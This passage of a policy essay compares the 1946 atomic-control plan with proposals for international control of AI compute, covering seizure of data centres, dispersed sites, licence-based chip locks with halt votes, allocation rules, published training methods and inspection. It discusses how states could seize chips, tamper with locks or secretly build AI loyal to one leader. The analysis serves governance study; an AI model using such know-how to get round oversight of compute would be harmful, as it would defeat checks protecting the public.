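The board wanted the Authority's charter to require that plants and stocks be spread among countries, so that if one country seized those in its territory, its rivals could seize those in theirs. The Authority would keep stocks of bomb material small, and denature or dilute them where it could. A state that seized the plants would still need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent", according to the text on Atomic Archive, and other governments could use that time to respond.

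A host state that seized a data centre would face almost no such delay. It could immediately start using any finished models it found on the site. If it had to bring its own, it could transfer the weights of a leading open model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 15 minutes. Training a large new model would take longer, but only weeks on a big cluster.

A host government's takeover of a data center would also be harder to detect. Instead of sending soldiers, which would be obvious, the government could give the local staff secret orders or threaten them. The building would look the same from a satellite and draw about the same power while the government used its chips.

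### Dispersed sites

Spreading the chips among several countries would limit what any one state could seize. A state hosting all of them could take everything, but if five states hosted equal shares, one that seized the chips on its territory would get only a fifth of the total, and the other four could respond by seizing theirs.

The difficulty is that most of the chips are now in the United States. If every state seized those on its own soil, the United States would get about 14.4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. To equalize their shares, the owner would have to move 6.2 million from the United States to China. At Epoch AI's ratio of power to chips, those chips would need almost 10 gigawatts of electricity, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. The owner could send newly made chips to China instead. But even if the stock grew 2.6-fold in a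 year and no other country got any of the increase, about 70% of the new chips would have to go to China, and it's hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that.

Dispersal also gives inspectors more sites to watch and more governments to bargain with. The compute organisation's supporters prefer a few large sites in remote areas, partly so that member states could bomb the sites with little loss of life if someone captured the organisation. That would be a check on the owner, but only if governments were willing to fire missiles at another country's territory.

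Kokotajlo says Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres is meant to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed after some years, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when the deal began, and a renewed race would go much faster. Destroying everything built since the deal would return both sides to where they started.

But at those rates of growth, the newer data centres would hold 90 to 99% of all compute. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037, because AI and robots do most of the rest. A country that destroyed the new chips would then wreck its own economy. The threat to destroy them would be more frightening than it is now but less believable, so a government might gamble that its rival would not carry it out.

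### Halt rights

A lock on the chips would restore some of the delay that the 1946 board counted on. In one simple version, each chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which several states must renew. A state that seized the data centre could use the chips until their licences ran out. The table shows how much computing it could do with 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed.

| Time until the licence expires | FLOP the seizing state could perform |
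|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A licence of a day or less would prevent a large training run, though an hour may be enough for a planned cyberattack with a finished model. Short licences would also leave little time to repair a broken cable or a failure in the renewing states' computers before every hospital and company that depended on the chips lost service. The lock would also have to resist tampering, because the host state would physically possess the chips and could spend as long as it liked trying to break the lock.

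The harder choice is how many states should be able to order a halt. Suppose ten states share the right. In any year, each has a 5% chance of wanting to stop lawful work for selfish reasons. If the owner commits a real abuse, each has an even chance of voting to stop it, since some will be allied with the abuser or afraid of it. If the states decide independently, the results are:

| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year | Chance of stopping a real abuse |
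|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 6 | Under 0.001% | 38% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Requiring about three of the ten votes to halt the chips looks by far the best, and the compute organisation's supporters suggest a similar threshold of around 30%. But real states do not decide independently. If three of the ten always voted together, they could halt the chips on their own, and a wrongful halt would be at least four times as likely. Under Plan A, where the United States and China can each halt the chips alone, the same assumptions give about a 10% chance of a wrongful halt each year and 64% over a decade.

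Someone must also decide when to restart the chips. If restarting them required the consent of the states that had stopped them, a minority could demand trade concessions or more computing time in return. If a simple majority could restart them, a captured owner might need only that majority to override the halt.

Governments could also use the locks beyond their original purpose, a risk that *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, calls "function creep". They could use a halt order written for runaway AI to switch off an opposition newspaper's servers or punish a country in a trade dispute. Requiring several states to agree gives some protection against this, but only if they don't share an interest in the abuse.

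### Allocation by a fixed rule

An owner that could give or refuse computing time at will could reward its friends. A published rule for allocating time would remove much of that discretion. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* similarly argues that regulating through limits on total FLOP is preferable to a central agency that grants licences, because the limits can apply equally to every company.

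States would still have to agree on the allocation rule. Basing it on present holdings would make the American lead permanent. If it followed population, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would be entitled to roughly 0.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents instead of more than 14 million. The compute organisation's supporters want quotas that move towards population and need, but need has no obvious unit, so officials would regain much of their discretion in measuring it.

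An auction would prevent political favouritism. The 1946 board thought the Authority could use competitive bids to decide which countries got its safe power stations, because countries short of coal or water power would offer more. An owner of chips could likewise rent them to the highest bidder and share the proceeds among its members by population, but the richest companies and governments would still get most of the computing.

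Any fixed rule would also go out of date quickly, because the owner would have to keep lowering a ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved. If the charter required every member to approve each change, the old ceiling would probably stay in force, but letting the owner's staff change it would give them back the power that the rule took away.

### Published algorithms

Publishing research protects people from a different abuse, in which someone secretly builds AI systems loyal to a single leader. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models and exactly which values they try to give them, while keeping customers' conversations private. He compares this to a food's ingredient label. Outside researchers could look for hidden instructions, and any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. An owner who cut off a critic's access would have less power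 over that critic if other companies sold equally good models.

Publishing the recipe would do little good under a single owner, because other companies would not have the chips to use it. Publication also helps states that are cheating and anyone who runs a cluster below the limit.

Another reason Alexander is less hopeful than Plan A's main authors is that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the duty to publish algorithms. Negotiators could reduce this danger by making the ban lapse automatically if companies stopped publishing, but a government that wanted the power could repeal that clause.

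### Monitoring without ownership

An international body that doesn't hold the chips cannot use them to govern anyone. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify the results. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The equipment might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A corrupt inspectorate could leak secrets, make false accusations or overlook a friend's violations, but it would need someone else's cooperation to use the chips.

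An inspectorate would enforce the rules more slowly than an owner, because it would have to report a forbidden training run and wait for governments to act. Two governments that both wanted to break the rules could also agree to ignore the reports. Giving the inspectorate the right to halt training runs would speed up the response, but it would also bring the risk of wrongful halts.

Foreign inspectors would also do little to prevent a government from abusing AI at home. A president might break no international rule by using permitted models on declared chips to spy on opponents or replace disloyal officials. Published records of how companies trained those models would help the public notice such abuse, but courts, legislatures and voters would still have to stop it.
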